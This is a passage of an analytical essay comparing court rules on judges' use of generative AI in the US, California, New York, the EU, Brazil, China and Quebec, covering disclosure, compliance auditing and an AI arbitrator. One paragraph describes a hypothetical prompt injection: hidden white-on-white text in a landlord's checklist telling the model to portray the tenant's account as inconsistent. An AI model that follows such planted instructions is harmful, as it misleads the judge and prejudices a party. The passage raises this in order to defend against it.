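The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate replaced his order. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance as general, non-technical suggestions. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, recommends independently verifying all output, and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

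The judiciary intended this guidance to apply only until it adopted a permanent policy. In June 2026, however, Judge Rodriguez told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026).

Judges have begun using AI for tasks closer to the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are exploring AI for drafting jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. One magistrate judge used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Jury instructions tell jurors what the law is, so a mistake in them can change a verdict, and a judge has little time to verify an answer during a hearing.

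California has a binding rule on generative AI, but it does not cover judges' use of AI to decide cases. Rule 10.430 took effect on 1 September 2025 (Judicial Council of California, *Judicial Branch Administration*, 2025). It requires courts that have not banned generative AI to adopt a policy on it (So, *California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court*, 2025). The Judicial Council's model policy covers everything staff do with AI, but covers judges only when they use it for tasks other than deciding cases (Judicial Council of California, 2025). For deciding cases, a separate text, Standard 10.80, recommends that judges protect confidential information, check the output for errors and bias, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

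New York's interim policy applies to all judges and staff. The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025) reports that the policy allows only approved products and makes AI training mandatory.

### The EU's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems courts use and leaves most questions about how judges work to national law. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The Act allows such systems but requires their developers to test and document them, design them for human oversight, and build in automatic logging. A court that uses one must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A person affected by the decision can ask for an explanation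 of the system's role.

The Act exempts some supporting tasks, including narrow procedural ones, preparatory ones and those that improve something a person has finished. A program that polishes a judge's completed text would probably be exempt, but one that interprets precedents probably would not. The preamble also excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will be hard to apply to some uses. Whether a system falls into the category depends on what its developer intends it for, and a judge may paste a case file into a general chatbot whose developer did not intend it for courts.

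The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, has drafted guidelines under which everyone keeps access to a human judge and a model's output never binds the court.

### Brazil and China use models more heavily

Brazil permits some of the uses that Quebec rules out. Its Supreme Court has had a drafting tool, MARIA, since December 2024 that helps summarize opinions and write the factual reports in appeals. Under Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in 2025, courts may use models to write supporting texts for judicial decisions if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version.

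Resolution 615 classifies tools by risk, and rates as high-risk those that assess evidence or conclude how the law applies to particular facts. Courts may still use these tools but must audit and monitor them, and a judge may never let a model decide alone. Brazil therefore lets judges ask a model to propose an outcome under these conditions, while Quebec would tell them not to ask. This makes Brazil's safeguards depend more heavily on whether judges catch mistakes.

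China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. AI output may serve only as a reference, and users, including parties, may stop using a court's AI service at any time. Within these limits, judges in Shenzhen have had a system since 2024 that helps at most stages of a case, including drafting the judgment.

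### Which tasks the rules allow

The table compares four systems. "Conditions" means that the rules allow the task if the judge takes certain precautions. "Forbidden" means that the wording prohibits the task, although Quebec's guidelines are presented as recommendations.

| Task | England and Wales | Quebec | US federal courts | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Silent | Conditions, but no draft judgments | Left to each court | Silent |
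| Searching for law | Advised against, except to recall known law | Conditions, and only in sources the judge specifies | Left to each court | Allowed |
| Summary | Conditions; judge reads the originals | Conditions; description only | Left to each court | Conditions |
| Drafting reasons | Forbidden if it displaces the judge's reasoning | Forbidden | Left to each court, with extreme caution on novel questions | Conditions; judge instructs and supervises |
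| Assessing evidence | Forbidden if it displaces the judge's assessment | Forbidden | Advised against delegating it | Conditions; high-risk |
| Proposing an outcome | Silent, though AI may not determine the outcome | Forbidden | Silent, though advised against delegating the decision | Conditions; high-risk |

California's standard for judges names none of these tasks and applies the same general precautions to all of them.

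The English rules leave a gap in the last row. A judge who asks a model who should win and then agrees with its answer has not let the model determine the outcome, but the answer may still have anchored the judge. "Displacing" a judge's reasoning is equally hard to define, because a judge can honestly adopt reasons that a model suggested first.

### What the safeguards can fix

Verification mainly addresses the objection that models invent law, though even trained readers miss some errors. It does much less to address bias, which cannot be detected from a single case file.

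Using approved tools mainly protects confidential information, but a court that buys a tool can also demand a stable version, notice of changes and details of how the developer tested it. These terms would reduce the secrecy and instability that worry critics. In England, a steering group must assess legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead. The group could include a paired test for bias in that assessment.

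Controlling what goes into the model protects against a risk that checking its output can miss. Both the English and the Quebec guidelines warn about hidden text, which a party can add to a document in white letters on a white background. Suppose the landlord's checklist contains a hidden instruction to describe the tenant's account as inconsistent. The judge would see a normal checklist, but the model would process the instruction and might follow it. The resulting description could make the judge trust the tenant less, even after the judge had checked every date in the summary. Converting documents to plain text before use would expose most such instructions.

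Logs preserve what a judge asked a model, even if the model has since changed, and can show whether the judge asked before or after deciding. They can't show why the model gave its answer, so they make the judge's use of the model less opaque, but not the model itself.

The ban on evaluative tasks does the most to limit bias and opacity. If a model never proposes a prison sentence, its unexplained tendency to favor longer ones cannot influence the judge through a proposal. Bias can still affect the decision through permitted tasks, for example if a summary describes a witness as "hostile" because of her dialect.

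### Should a judge tell the parties?

Court rules differ on whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Under the English guidance, judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, which may include AI. Quebec's guidelines impose no duty to tell the parties, although the checklist includes whether the use would hold up if disclosed. The American interim guidance recommends considering whether to disclose, and to whom. Brazil lets judges decide whether to mention AI in the judgment but requires the court's internal system to record its use automatically.

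Parties can't contest something they don't know about. If a model summarized the deposit file and omitted the photograph, the tenant is the person most likely to notice, but she won't see the summary unless somebody tells her it exists. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, also argues from judicial independence. Canada's constitution guarantees anyone charged with an offence an independent tribunal, free of outside influence, and she doubts that using a system whose reasoning even its designers can't follow is compatible with that guarantee.

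Judges reply that they have never had to disclose what their clerks do, and a clerk may write the entire first draft. Confidentiality lets a judge try out a bad idea and abandon it. The judgment must be justified by its published reasons, whoever suggested them. A duty to disclose would also give losing parties a reason to appeal over the tool instead of the result. And as models become part of ordinary databases and word processors, almost every judgment would carry the same uninformative notice.

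The dispute is about how closely a model resembles a clerk. The comparison is fair when the model finds a case that the judge then reads, but weaker when the model characterizes evidence. A judge can ask a clerk how they reached a view, and the clerk owes the court an honest answer. Another difference is that researchers can test a model for bias, whereas no such test exists for a judge's clerk. A tenant who knew which product the judge had used might be able to cite a test that showed bias against people who write as she does.

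One of Quebec's recommendations avoids much of this dispute by saying that judges should not use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to argue about it. This applies the ordinary right to be heard, and it would make equal sense for a clerk's private research. A judge who wanted to rely on a chatbot's answer about whether a trampoline is landscaping would first have to show that answer to the parties.

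A sensible rule would therefore base disclosure on what the model contributed. Courts don't need to tell the parties that a model corrected spelling, but if it summarized the evidence or suggested a ground that neither side had raised, the parties should know while they can still respond. The public has a more general interest, which a court can meet with a published statement. Law Times reports that Justice Jill Presser of Ontario told a webinar that courts should explain how they will use AI and, just as importantly, how they won't. Canada's Federal Court has gone further and promised not to use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without first consulting the public, according to Mondaq.

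### Who checks whether judges comply

Very little is known about compliance with these rules. Most known violations came to light because a model invented something that a party could check. Asking a model which witness to believe is a more serious breach of most of these rules than citing a fake case, but it leaves no comparable trace in the judgment.

Some judges may break the rules unintentionally. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024) notes that software companies now build generative AI into many ordinary products and that some judges may be using it without knowing. Rules also tend not to cover the people who do much of the research. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that only three courts said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.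 In both the Mississippi and the New Jersey orders, the false material came from a clerk or an intern.

Few of the texts provide for enforcement. Quebec's are recommendations, and the American interim guidance is a set of suggestions. Courts mostly rely instead on appeals and discipline, which usually begin only after someone notices a problem.

Brazil's automatic records could support a better method, though it wouldn't work in courts that keep no such records. An auditor could take a random sample of judgments, compare each one with the record, and count how often a judge asked a model to weigh evidence or draft a conclusion. Judges would object, with some reason, to outsiders reading their deliberations, but a senior judge from another court could do the audit and publish only the totals.

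### An AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private organization that handles disputes outside the courts, lets a model propose the whole decision. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The system sorts their claims and evidence, prompts them to confirm that it has represented their arguments correctly, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

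Some of the objections are weaker here than in court. The parties know about the model and have accepted it, unlike those in the Quebec arbitration, who had chosen a person. There is no live testimony, so nobody has to judge a witness's manner. The confirmation step lets each side point out a missing document before the analysis starts. The award also sets no precedent, so a misreading of the law in one case does not bind parties in later ones.

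The human arbitrator still starts from a finished draft, the arrangement most likely to produce anchoring. The losing party will struggle to correct a legal mistake, because courts rarely overturn an award for an error of law. Consent is also worth less if a large company writes the contract and a small builder has to accept its terms to get the work.

Courts could copy the confirmation step by having the judge send both parties a model's summary before the hearing. They cannot easily copy the consent, because criminal defendants and tenants sued by their landlords have not chosen to be in court.
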